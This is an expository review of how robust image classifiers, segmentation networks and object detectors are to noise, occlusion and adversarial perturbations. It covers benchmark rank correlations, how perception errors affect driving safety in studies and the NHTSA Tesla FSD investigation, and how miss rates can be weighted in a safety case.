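According to Rusak and colleagues, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved for a simple classification task that robustness to $L_\infty$ perturbations does not transfer to $L_1$ perturbations or to rotations and translations, nor does it transfer in the other direction. Tramèr and Boneh supported the proof with experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

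Real networks can still gain under several norms at once. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with $L_\infty$ attacks only and then tested with PGD under three norms:

| Training | Clean | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | $L_2$, 0.5 | $L_1$, 7.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 40.8% |
| Standard adversarial | 83.8% | 52.8% | 63.7% | 51.0% |
| TRADES | 81.4% | 53.2% | 62.4% | 49.7% |
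| MART | 79.6% | 51.9% | 61.4% | 52.4% |

TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training. TRADES penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, and MART gives more weight to images the network gets wrong.

The transfer to $L_2$ is large, though the budget was modest. The transfer to $L_1$ is much smaller, about ten points, even though an $L_1$ budget of 7.8 lets an attacker change only seven colour values from black to white. The $L_2$ and $L_1$ figures are less certain because the study used the stronger AutoAttack only for $L_\infty$. The PGD search under $L_1$ may have missed errors, especially on the ordinary network.

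The rankings also changed with the norm. Of these three methods, TRADES was the most robust under $L_\infty$ and the least robust under $L_1$, while MART was the reverse. MART was also the least accurate of all five methods on CIFAR-10-C. However, the differences under attack were only one to three points.

### Training against information loss

There is much less evidence on information loss. In the experiment by Laugros and colleagues, adversarially trained networks kept 93% to 95% of their accuracy when squares hid part of the image, and the ordinary network kept 95%. That left hardly any room for improvement, because the squares measured only 5% to 15% of the image size. The result doesn't show how adversarial training affects larger obstructions, such as a car hiding half of a pedestrian.

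Random masking during training helped MIC-BEV cope with lost cameras, but training on the most harmful masks can make a network less robust to them. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, attacked CIFAR-10 images with black masks of two by two pixels, placed where they did the most harm. Adversarial training against these masks reduced the errors they caused when there were many training images, but increased those errors when there were few.

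Their explanation uses a linear classifier with more input values than training images. One value carries the signal, say +6 for a pedestrian and −6 for none. The other values are random, with a standard deviation of 1, and are unrelated to the class. An attack can weaken the signal by 4.5, but the classifier can still get the right answer from the remaining 1.5.

With so few examples, chance differences in the random values also happen to separate the training images. A classifier that separates them by the widest margin uses both the signal and these chance differences. The weight it gives the signal, relative to the random values, is

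$$\frac{6-\epsilon}{\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the budget in training and $\gamma$ measures how well the chance differences separate the training images. Suppose $\gamma$ is 3. Ordinary training gives a relative weight of 2. Adversarial training with a budget of 4.5 gives 0.5, because the network only ever sees the weakened signal and leans on chance instead.

The chance differences don't recur in new images, where they are just noise. When an attack weakens the signal to 1.5, the first classifier's score is 2 × 1.5 = 3 standard deviations from an error, and it fails on 0.1% of images. The second classifier, which was trained against this attack, is only 0.75 standard deviations from an error and fails on 23%.

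The proof covers only linear classifiers, but the CIFAR-10 experiment shows that deep networks can behave the same way. A driving data set may contain many pedestrians but few wheelchair users. Training on heavy occlusion could then make the network better at finding pedestrians but worse at finding wheelchair users, so engineers who use it should measure the results for rare groups separately.

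## Whether models rank the same under each family

A company that buys a perception network usually has no influence over its training and must choose from a list of finished networks, with limited time to test them. If the network most robust to noise is usually also the most robust to attacks and occlusion, one quick test could rank the whole list. Training experiments can't show whether this is true, because they change one thing at a time, while the networks on the list differ in architecture, size, data and training method all at once.

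### Rank correlation with five networks

Suppose a buyer tests five networks and gets these accuracies (the numbers are invented):

| Network | Clean | Noise | Attack | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 63% | 20% | 74% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 31% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 56% | 12% | 52% |
| D | 60% | 43% | 25% | 51% |
| E | 50% | 39% | 8% | 45% |

To compare two tests, the buyer ranks the networks from 1 to 5 on each and notes the difference $d$ between each network's two ranks. For $n$ networks, Spearman's rank correlation is

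$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation, $r_s$, is 1 if both tests give the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C, D, E under noise and B, D, A, C, E under attack. The differences in rank for A to E are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 0, their squares add up to 10, and $r_s = 1 - 60/120 = 0.5$. Seven of the ten pairs of networks are in the same order under both tests, but A, the best network under noise, is third under attack.

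Ranks make it possible to compare tests that use different scales, such as severity and perturbation budget. However, in a ranking, a lead of 0.1 percentage points counts as much as a lead of 20 points.

### How clean accuracy creates agreement

Noise and occlusion put the five networks in exactly the same order, so $r_s = 1$. Clean accuracy gives that order too. To see what the modifications themselves did, the buyer can divide each result by the network's clean accuracy:

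| Share of clean accuracy kept | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 70% | 75% | 80% | 72% | 78% |
| Occlusion | 82% | 88% | 74% | 85% | 90% |

C now ranks first under noise and last under occlusion, and the rank correlation is 0, so all of the agreement came from clean accuracy. A is still the best choice for either condition because it gets the most images right, but the buyer could have picked it without running the noise test.

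Dividing by clean accuracy can also introduce a shared error. If a tester measures a network's clean accuracy too low, both shares rise, which makes the two tests appear to agree.

### A comparison of 326 image classifiers

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 publicly available ImageNet classifiers on nine properties, three of which concern robustness. For adversarial robustness, they measured accuracy under FGSM and under ten steps of PGD, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, divided each by clean accuracy, and took the geometric mean of the two ratios. A network that keeps 36% of its clean accuracy under FGSM and 4% under PGD therefore scores $\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.04} = 0.12$. Corruption robustness is the share of clean accuracy kept on ImageNet-C, and the third measure is the share kept on unfamiliar kinds of picture, including sketches and silhouettes.

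| Pair of measures | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Attack and corruption | 0.01 |
| Attack and unfamiliar pictures | −0.08 |
| Corruption and unfamiliar pictures | 0.80 |
| Clean accuracy and attack | 0.44 |
| Clean accuracy and corruption | 0.62 |

With 326 unrelated networks, chance would rarely produce a correlation beyond about ±0.11. The correlation of 0.01 is therefore good evidence that attack and corruption rankings had almost no relationship across the whole collection.

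More accurate networks also tended to keep a larger share of their accuracy under both attack and corruption, so dividing by clean accuracy did not remove its influence. The usual correction for a third quantity gives

$$\frac{0.01 - 0.44\times 0.62}{\sqrt{(1-0.44^2)(1-0.62^2)}} \approx -0.37.$$

Among networks of similar accuracy, those that did better under attack therefore tended to do somewhat worse under corruption.

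One group of networks may explain much of this. The collection includes 19 convolutional architectures trained with each of three newer recipes, which combine several modern techniques. With the longest recipe, clean accuracy was 80%, about the same as the 79% from ordinary training, but the attack score rose from 0.12 to 0.47 and the corruption score fell from 0.50 to 0.06. The group contains up to 57 networks, about a sixth of the collection, which is enough to pull the correlation down.

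The results for subgroups fit this explanation. Attack and corruption robustness were positively correlated among transformers and negatively correlated among convolutional networks. The negative correlation appeared only in those trained on the standard ImageNet data, not in those trained on a larger version.

The two shorter recipes lowered the corruption score just as sharply, to 0.06 and 0.04. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipes fit the networks too closely to the training images. A mismatch in how the test program prepared the images could also lower the scores this way, so this result needs an independent check.

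*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which introduced the earlier benchmark ARES-Bench, reported a positive correlation between adversarial and corruption robustness within a given architecture. When Hesse and colleagues picked a similar set of networks from their own collection, they got a correlation of 0.65. The same tests gave 0.01 on a different list of networks, so a buyer can't assume that a published correlation holds for another list.

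### Two attacks, two rankings

Hesse and colleagues also repeated the adversarial test with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. The mean score fell from 0.2 to 0.04, and the rank correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.64, even though both tests belong to the same family and are meant to measure the same property. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two tests agree on the order of about 73% of pairs of models, compared with 50% by chance.

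| Networks | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 11 with ordinary training | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 11 with adversarial training | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 19 with ordinary training | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 19 with the longest new recipe | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The new recipe looks almost as robust as adversarial training under FGSM and PGD, but nearly all of that robustness disappears under AutoAttack, where it scores 0.05. This score is hard to reconcile with Hesse and colleagues' suggestion that the recipe moves the decision boundaries further from the images. Gradient masking is a more likely explanation, since it makes errors harder for FGSM and PGD to find without removing them.

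The higher AutoAttack score of the adversarially trained networks is also odd. A better search within the same budget should find at least as many errors, so the two tests probably differed in some other way. A smaller budget for AutoAttack would explain the higher score.

The choice of attack also changed which networks ranked highest overall. Hesse and colleagues combine all nine properties into one score, measuring each by how many standard deviations a network lies above or below the average. None of the top five networks had adversarial training when the attacks were FGSM and PGD, but all five did when the attack was AutoAttack. Most networks scored close to zero for adversarial robustness under AutoAttack, which reduced the standard deviation to 0.03. A network that scored 0.70 was therefore 22 standard deviations above the mean, and adversarial robustness made up most of its overall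 score.

### Why scores near zero can't rank networks

When an attack defeats almost every network, the order of the remaining scores is largely due to chance. Suppose two equally weak networks each have a 0.2% chance of labelling an attacked image correctly. On a test of 1,000 images, each will get about two right, and in about four out of five such tests, one will score higher by chance. A rank correlation will treat this as a real difference. The test shows that neither network withstands the attack, but not which is better.

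A smaller budget can spread the scores out again. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) ran AutoAttack on 118 classifiers with budgets of a quarter, a half and one brightness level, chosen to keep the networks distinguishable. It compared the results with 106 other benchmarks. Most of these measure similarity to human or animal vision, but one group measures performance on practical tasks, including some that use images with reduced contrast. At the two smaller budgets, the average score on that group explained up to 27% of the variation in accuracy under attack, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. At the largest budget, the link was no longer statistically significant. Correlations with individual benchmarks varied widely, and some changed considerably with the budget. A correlation found at one attack strength may therefore not hold at another,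 even when scores are well above zero.

### Segmentation networks and object detectors

Most of this evidence comes from image classification, but cars need object detection and segmentation. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* ranked its 76 segmentation models by their lowest score over three attacks and by their lowest over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3. Almost all the models fail under $L_\infty$ attacks at 8/255, so those attacks gave no meaningful ranking to compare with the one under corruptions.

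Models that did well on clean images also tended to do well under $L_2$ attacks. The benchmark is inconsistent about how robustness to attacks relates to robustness to corruptions. The main discussion describes the correlation as positive but not strong, an appendix reports no high correlation, and the summary table lists a strong positive one. The more cautious descriptions are safer to rely on, especially since the benchmark concludes that improving one kind of robustness may not improve the other.

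The $L_2$ attacks were also much milder. They took 20 steps of size 0.1, which can move an image by at most 2 units if each step has that length. Changing every value of a 512 by 512 colour image by 8/255 moves it by about 28 units. Clean accuracy and robustness to $L_2$ attacks may agree partly because the attacks changed the images so little.

Among the benchmark's 61 object detectors, clean performance correlated strongly with corruption robustness, but corruption robustness did not correlate with attack robustness. The corruption scores were near zero because each was the detector's worst result across all corruptions, and almost every detector failed on a few of them, such as the versions of fog and motion blur that use the distance to each point in the scene. These few corruptions largely determined the ranking, so the lack of correlation is weak evidence that corruption and attack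 robustness are unrelated.

A single design, the detector TOOD, provides better evidence. It coped comparatively well with corruptions. Under attack, it did comparatively well with one backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image) but was among the worst detectors with another. Someone who chose TOOD for its results under corruption could therefore have ended up with either the version that resisted attacks comparatively well or the one that did not.

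Rankings on one image collection may not hold on another either. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* compared segmentation results on ADE20K, which contains varied everyday scenes, with results on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes. Clean scores on the two agreed closely, but robustness to corruptions and to $L_2$ attacks was only weakly correlated. A car manufacturer therefore needs robustness results from street scenes, even if it accepts a clean ranking from another collection.

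### Differences between image libraries

Small differences in software can also change a ranking. *RobustART* (2021) compared 49 existing architectures and 1,200 networks designed by automatic search. It tested them on attacks, natural corruptions and "system noise", the small differences that arise when different programs decode or resize the same image. These differences aren't random, because the same program makes the same change every time. They matter if the developer trained a network with one image library and the car uses another.

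*Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) measured how image decoding and resizing software affects the accuracy of ImageNet networks. Three common decoding libraries gave accuracies within 0.01% of one another, while a fourth typically made a difference of about 1%. The resizing method mattered more, and its effect varied between architectures that needed similar amounts of computation. Within an architecture, larger networks were usually more robust to different resizing methods, but size had no clear effect on robustness to different decoders. A buyer comparing two networks that are a percentage point apart under noise should therefore check that both were tested with the same image software.

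### Four medical classifiers

A small test on medical images shows how both the family of modification and the scoring method can change which model looks best. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, trained four small classifiers on seven image collections, with only 50 training images per class. They tested them with five corruptions and with FGSM and PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The table gives each model's average rank over the seven collections, where 1 is best:

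| Test | ABMIL | Minimal-ViT | TransMIL | ZACH-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 3.29 | 3.43 | 1.71 | 1.57 |
| Corruptions | 3.14 | 3.29 | 2.00 | 1.57 |
| FGSM | 3.00 | 2.57 | 2.43 | 2.00 |
| PGD | 2.00 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.29 |

The models rank in the same order under corruption as on clean images. ABMIL is third in both cases, but last under FGSM and first under PGD. Someone choosing a model based only on FGSM would therefore have rejected the one that did best under PGD, the stronger attack.

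Relative scoring changes the order again. ABMIL kept 96% of its clean performance under corruption, the highest share of the four, while ZACH-ViT kept 92%. But ABMIL's clean scores were lower on most collections. On images of organs, ABMIL's score fell 7%, from 0.224 to 0.209, while ZACH-ViT's fell 14%, from 0.388 to 0.334, but was still clearly higher.

Four models are too few for a useful correlation, since two unrelated tests would put them in the same order one time in 24. Some PGD scores are also close to zero. On one collection, ABMIL came first with 0.040 and the others scored between 0.008 and 0.011. The test shows that reversals happen, but not how common they are among larger networks.

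### The missing ranking for information loss

Very little of this evidence covers information loss. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero included cutout, which hides part of the image, but their ranking averages the cutout results with those for noise, blur, compression and changes of brightness and contrast. A model could therefore do badly on cutout and still rank well. *Beyond Accuracy* and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* both used ImageNet-C, which has no corruption that blacks out part of an image, so neither study shows whether the best network under noise or attack is also the best when a van hides half of a pedestrian.

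The closest evidence compares types of network. Hesse and colleagues matched 46 pairs of convolutional networks and transformers by size. The transformers kept 69% of their accuracy under corruption and the convolutional networks 62%. Under attack, the transformers scored 0.20 and the convolutional networks 0.11, a difference that was not statistically significant. Transformers also did better in the patch-removal test of Naseer and colleagues, but by a far larger margin, partly because of how ResNet50 reacted to the black fill. A buyer might reasonably include some transformers on the list for this reason, but the comparison doesn't help in choosing among them.

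### Choosing which networks to test further

A rank correlation can help a buyer decide which networks to test next. Suppose the buyer has 30 candidates, and a noise test is quick while a thorough attack takes days. If the two rankings correlate at 0.8 on networks like these, they will agree on about 80% of pairs, again assuming bell-shaped scores. Dropping the bottom third after the noise test is then a reasonable risk. If the correlation is near zero, as it was across the 326 classifiers, dropping the bottom half will remove the network that is best under attack about half of the time.

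The buyer can estimate the correlation by running both tests on a sample of the candidates, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. With ten networks and two unrelated tests, chance alone produces a correlation beyond ±0.65 about one time in 20. The buyer can also check whether clean accuracy predicts the second ranking just as well, because if it does, the noise test adds nothing to the prediction.

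The remaining candidates still need the other tests, with a separate result for each test. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard with results for more than 120 models, keeps separate rankings for $L_\infty$ attacks, $L_2$ attacks and common corruptions. A buyer of a pedestrian detector would need to add a ranking for occlusion and look at the scores as well as the ranks. ABMIL, for example, had the best average rank under PGD but kept only 30% of its performance on clean inputs.

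## When a wrong output becomes unsafe driving

Many wrong outputs make no difference to how a car drives, because the car acts on a stream of images, often combined with data from other sensors. A test score still counts every error, wherever it appears in the image and however briefly it lasts.

### From one frame to the brakes

*Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, 2022) divides an autonomous vehicle into three modules. The perception module describes the surroundings, the planning module makes the driving decisions, and the execution module carries them out. Many cars also track objects from frame to frame and combine several sensors before planning a path.

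A simple tracker might report a pedestrian as long as the network finds one in at least three of the last five frames. If the network misses the pedestrian in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the tracker loses the pedestrian only about 0.9% of the time. Tracking therefore tends to correct errors caused by sensor noise, which is different in every frame. Dirt on a lens, a parked van or a sticker on a sign can cause the same error in many consecutive frames, leaving the tracker with no correct recent frames to use. Errors under noise can also cluster, since a pedestrian in dark clothes is hard to see in every frame of a night scene.

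At 50 km/h, a car whose camera takes 20 images per second travels 0.7 metres between images. A tracker can compensate for one noisy frame by assuming that everything kept moving as before. If something blocks the camera for ten seconds, the car travels 139 metres in that time, and people who were out of view at the start may have stepped into the road.

Combining sensors helps when an error affects only one of them. A printed pattern that fools a camera network usually leaves the distances measured by a lidar unchanged, but dense fog can weaken cameras and lidar together, so the combined network loses information too. The benefit also depends on which sensor the combined network relies on most. BEVFusion, for example, depended far more on its lidar than on its cameras.

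An error's effect on planning depends more on its position than on whether information loss, noise or an adversarial perturbation caused it. A false pedestrian on a lawn leaves the planned path unchanged, while one in the car's lane can make the car brake. An attacker can try to place errors in the lane, where random errors appear only by chance.

The brakes need enough distance. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate the stopping distance in metres as

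$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 f},$$

where $s$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction between tyres and road. At 30 mph (48.3 km/h), with a reaction time of one second, the car needs 25.8 metres on dry asphalt ($f = 0.75$) and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt ($f = 0.25$). If the network recognizes an obstacle half a second late, the car loses another 6.7 metres.

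The formula assumes that the tyres use all the available friction, although Vassilev and colleagues describe this as a comfortable stop. On the dry road, that means slowing by about 7 metres per second every second, which is emergency braking. A gentler stop, at 3 metres per second every second, would take about 43 metres.

### Attacks on detection and their effect on the path

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021) connected two object detectors to a path planner and attacked the detectors' input images. The detectors, DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, use a pair of cameras to draw three-dimensional boxes around objects. In each of 600 street scenes from KITTI, the planner looked for a path to a goal 15 metres ahead, either in the same lane or in the next lane to the left or right. The safe driving rate is the share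 of scenes in which the planner found a path that led to no collision.

The perturbation attack used PGD, while the patch attack tried to create a false object. These are the results for a car that keeps to its lane:

| Detector | Attack | Average precision (easy objects) | Safe driving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSGN | none | 70.9% | 95.8% |
| DSGN | perturbation, one step | 22.0% | 96.0% |
| DSGN | perturbation, three steps | almost 0% | 95.8% |
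| DSGN | patch aimed at the car's lane | 65.0% | 95.8% |
| Stereo R-CNN | none | 56.5% | 95.3% |
| Stereo R-CNN | patch anywhere in the image | 53.2% | 80.1% |
| Stereo R-CNN | patch aimed at the car's lane | 47.8% | 54.7% |

The perturbations almost eliminated DSGN's precision without affecting its safe driving rate. For Stereo R-CNN, the aimed patch lowered precision by less than nine points but lowered the safe driving rate by about 41 points.

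Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the false objects appeared. Perturbations created many, but almost all were beside the road, outside the car's path. They suspected that the varied texture of the roadside is easier to turn into a false object than plain asphalt. When they replaced the roadside texture with road texture in example scenes, the false objects beside the road disappeared. A patch creates only a few false objects, which hardly affects average precision, but one of them may block the lane.

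The precision score is also stricter than a planner needs. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true one by more than 70%. If the box around a four-metre-long car shifts forward by 0.8 metres, the overlap falls to 67% and the detection counts as an error, although the planner still receives a box for the car ahead. Zhang and colleagues observed slight shifts of this kind.

Most of the patch's effect on safe driving came from scenes in which the planner found no path. With the aimed patch, the share of scenes in which it found one fell from 96.4% to 57.5%. Among the paths it found, the share that led to a collision rose from 1.1% to 4.7%. A real car without a path would presumably brake, which can be dangerous in traffic but is not a crash.

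The perturbations also did more harm than the table shows. The strongest ones reduced Stereo R-CNN's safe driving rate in its own lane from 95.3% to 87.4%. When a car using DSGN moved to the right, they more than tripled the collision rate, from 1.7% to 5.9%.

These perturbations maximized the detector's total error, wherever it occurred. An attacker who wants a crash could instead search for a perturbation that hides the car in front, and the experiment doesn't show how often that would succeed. DSGN resisted the patches much better than Stereo R-CNN, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a module that combines features at several scales. But the two detectors also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

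### Modified images in two driving simulators

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested 32 kinds of modification, none of them computed against the network. They applied them to a single component, the segmentation network SegFormer, using computer-generated street scenes, and to a complete driving system, DAVE-2, a network that converts each camera image directly into steering and throttle commands.

DAVE-2 drove on ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. With five strengths per modification, that makes 50 runs for each modification in each simulator. A run failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds. Without modifications, there were no failures. These are some of the results, with segmentation scored by overlap:

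| Modification | Segmentation score | Failures in Udacity (of 50) | Failures in Donkey Car (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 2 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 7 | 1 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 23 | 5 |
| Snow | 0.64 | 35 | 2 |
| Splatter (black patches) | 0.65 | 21 | 17 |
| Cutout (black rectangles) | 0.64 | 8 | 17 |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 5 | 24 |

Impulse noise was among the most damaging modifications for segmentation but caused only two failures in 100 drives, while splatter barely affected segmentation and caused 38. Across Gaussian, Poisson, impulse and speckle noise, 4% of drives failed, compared with 32% for splatter and cutout.

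The car's movement may explain part of this. One wrong steering command shifts the car very little before the next image arrives, so random errors can cancel out on the road even without a tracker. Covering part of the road may cause steering errors in the same direction for longer. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the modifications also change the images by different amounts.

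A larger weakness of the comparison between component and system is that segmentation and driving used different networks, tasks and images. Some modifications may therefore have had a larger effect on DAVE-2 just because it is a different network. A cleaner test would feed SegFormer's output to a planner and measure the segmentation errors and the driving in the same runs.

The dangerous modifications differed even between the two simulators. Snow was far worse in Udacity than in Donkey Car, while contrast was far worse in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues point to how the simulators model the car's movement, since Udacity simulates wheel friction and Donkey Car doesn't. The two versions of DAVE-2 were also trained on different data. An engineer therefore can't use the failure rate from one simulator as an estimate for a real car.

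The failure counts also combine different kinds of events. All 35 failures in Udacity's snow were cars leaving the road. In Donkey Car, increased colour saturation caused 27 failures, all of them cars that stayed on the road but ran out of time. Driving that slowly may be a nuisance or a hazard.

Further training on modified images improved both segmentation and driving. In simulated fog, the segmentation score rose from 0.37 to 0.52 and the share of successful drives from 14% to 57%. The largest reported gain, from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, is probably a misprint, because the other percentages fit a set of 14 roads, and the seven failures listed before training would then mean a starting success rate of 50%. The extra training also made the steering less smooth in most conditions, which a segmentation score does not measure.

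### Recognizing a stop sign in time

Vassilev and colleagues, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested whether detectors would recognize a stop sign early enough for the car to stop. They ran five detectors on the same images and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their confidence in the sign, counting any confidence below 0.20 as zero. At 30 mph on a dry road, the mean had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, and then stay at least that high.

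Vassilev and colleagues measure sensitivity by the standard deviation of the detectors' confidence scores. If three of the five detectors have a confidence of 0.9 and the other two miss the sign, the mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.44, which clearly indicates disagreement. If all five miss it, the standard deviation is zero. As they point out, a low value can therefore mean that every detector is right or that every detector has failed, so the standard deviation is only useful together with the mean.

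The first set of tests combined five weather settings, each at three levels, with four degrees of occlusion, which gives 972 simulated scenes. Another 1,056 used harsher weather and more obstacles, including trees, graffiti and adversarial patches. Fog and a low sun did the most damage. These are some of the failures that Vassilev and colleagues describe in detail:

| Scene | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it stays above 0.75 |
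|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, ambulance covers part of the sign | about 0 | 13.5 m |
| Rain at night, same ambulance | about 0 | 12.5 m |
| Clear weather, sign with altered colour and texture | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Fog and low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In the first scene, the car would travel 13.4 metres during its one-second reaction time and only begin to brake as it reached the sign. Covering part of the sign delayed recognition, while altering its appearance made the network's confidence unstable. As the car approached in clear weather, mean confidence in the altered sign fell from 0.65 to 0.15, rose to 0.70, then fell to 0.42.

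Two runs with a real vehicle show why the timing of an error matters. A person partly blocked the sign in both. At 10 mph, the mean confidence passed 0.75 at 28 metres, dropped to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered by 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. A tracker that retained the detection for a second or two could have covered the drop. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was closer than its stopping distance of about 19 metres, and the mean confidence passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. A tracker couldn't have helped in this run, because there was no earlier detection to retain.

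A human drove the vehicle in both runs, and the detectors did not control the brakes. When Vassilev and colleagues call a scene unsafe, they mean that recognition came too late or was unstable, not that a car failed to stop. Their criterion also averages five detectors, which is not how any particular car makes decisions. If three of the five detected the sign with full confidence, a majority vote would accept it, but the mean confidence could still be too low.

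### Attacks on the sign recognition of commercial cars

Memory is also a likely reason why attacks on traffic signs have worked less well outside the laboratory. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published physical attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function, but they didn't carry over reliably to other systems. The overall success rate was much lower than the researchers expected from earlier work on academic networks.

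They found that commercial systems commonly use spatial memorization, in which a system keeps a recognized sign in memory until the car has passed its location. An attack that hides a stop sign must then succeed throughout the approach. Suppose the camera records 20 usable frames of the sign and the attack has a 95% chance of hiding it in each one. If the frames were independent and one detection were enough for the system to remember the sign, the attack would hide it completely on only $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of approaches.

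The same memory makes false signs more dangerous. A pattern that produces a false speed limit in only 5% of frames would do so at least once on 64% of approaches, and the system might then keep the false limit. The success rate per frame can therefore overstate or understate an attack's danger, depending on the attack. These percentages only illustrate the effect, because real frames aren't independent and a system may require several detections before it stores a sign.

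### Poor visibility on real roads

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of how Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) behaves when its cameras can't see well. FSD is a widely used driver-assistance system that controls the car under the driver's supervision. According to ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*, Tesla had reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

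In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which could lead it to seek a recall, Transport Topics reported. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. It lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents that may be related.

FSD relies only on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA is concerned that this software, in both its original and updated versions, fails to detect poor visibility or to warn the driver properly. Opening an engineering analysis to examine such a concern does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect in the cars.

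NHTSA was more definite about individual crashes. When it closed the preliminary evaluation, it wrote that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla's own analysis was that a software update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla began work on the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. In April 2025, it said publicly that a new way of processing camera data eliminated the problem with glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when the update had reached customers or which cars had it.

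The engineering analysis was still open in the summer of 2026. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, asked Tesla for more information about how well the system can detect poor visibility and alert the driver in time. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) allowed Tesla to submit some of its answers after the original deadline of 12 August.

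Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a crash rate, because the count doesn't include the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The documents do not establish that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

The investigation is about the second verdict in an information-loss test, whether a system reports that its perception has failed. The timing of that report also matters, because human reaction times range from about half a second to two seconds, according to Vassilev and colleagues. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs two seconds travels 56 metres before starting to brake. A test that records only whether a warning appeared would therefore pass a system that warned too late.

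## What each result can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The maker of a driverless shuttle, for example, might argue that the shuttle detects pedestrians reliably enough on a fixed route at up to 30 km/h. Test results such as benchmark scores are part of the evidence, but to estimate how often the shuttle will miss someone on that route, the maker also needs to know how often each test condition occurs there.

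### Adding up the misses

Suppose the shuttle meets pedestrians in three conditions (the numbers are invented):

| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 94% | 0.1% | 0.094% |
| Wet lens | 5% | 2% | 0.100% |
| Heavy noise | 1% | 10% | 0.100% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.294% |

Each contribution is the share of encounters multiplied by the miss rate:

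$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_i P(c_i)\,P(\text{miss}\mid c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the $i$-th condition. The detector misses about three pedestrians in 1,000, and two thirds of the misses come from the 6% of encounters with a wet lens or heavy noise.

On a rainier route, with a wet lens in 20% of encounters and a clean image in 79%, the same detector would miss 0.579%, about twice as many. No test of the network could reveal this difference, because the network hasn't changed. The frequencies have to come from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

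A test set can easily get these frequencies wrong. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, recommend checking whether, and how often, each specified condition appears in the data. They also warn against adding rare scenes to the test data used to estimate overall performance. If a third of the shuttle's test images came from each condition, the unweighted miss rate would be 4.0%, nearly 14 times the true figure. Testing each condition separately and weighting the results by how often each condition really occurs avoids this error.

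Each number in the sum needs its own evidence:

- **Frequencies.** The maker can record the shuttle's own cameras over at least a year. It should count encounters with pedestrians instead of hours of driving, since fewer people may be out in the rain.
- **Miss rates.** These need real images from each condition, because a simulated wet lens at severity 3 doesn't correspond to any particular amount of rain. A miss should also mean that the system found the pedestrian too late to stop, which a score for single frames doesn't measure.
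- **Sample sizes.** With 40 misses in 400 independent encounters, the 95% range for the miss rate in heavy noise is about 7% to 13%. Clean images need far more encounters. Even 10 misses in 10,000 leave a range of 0.05% to 0.18%.

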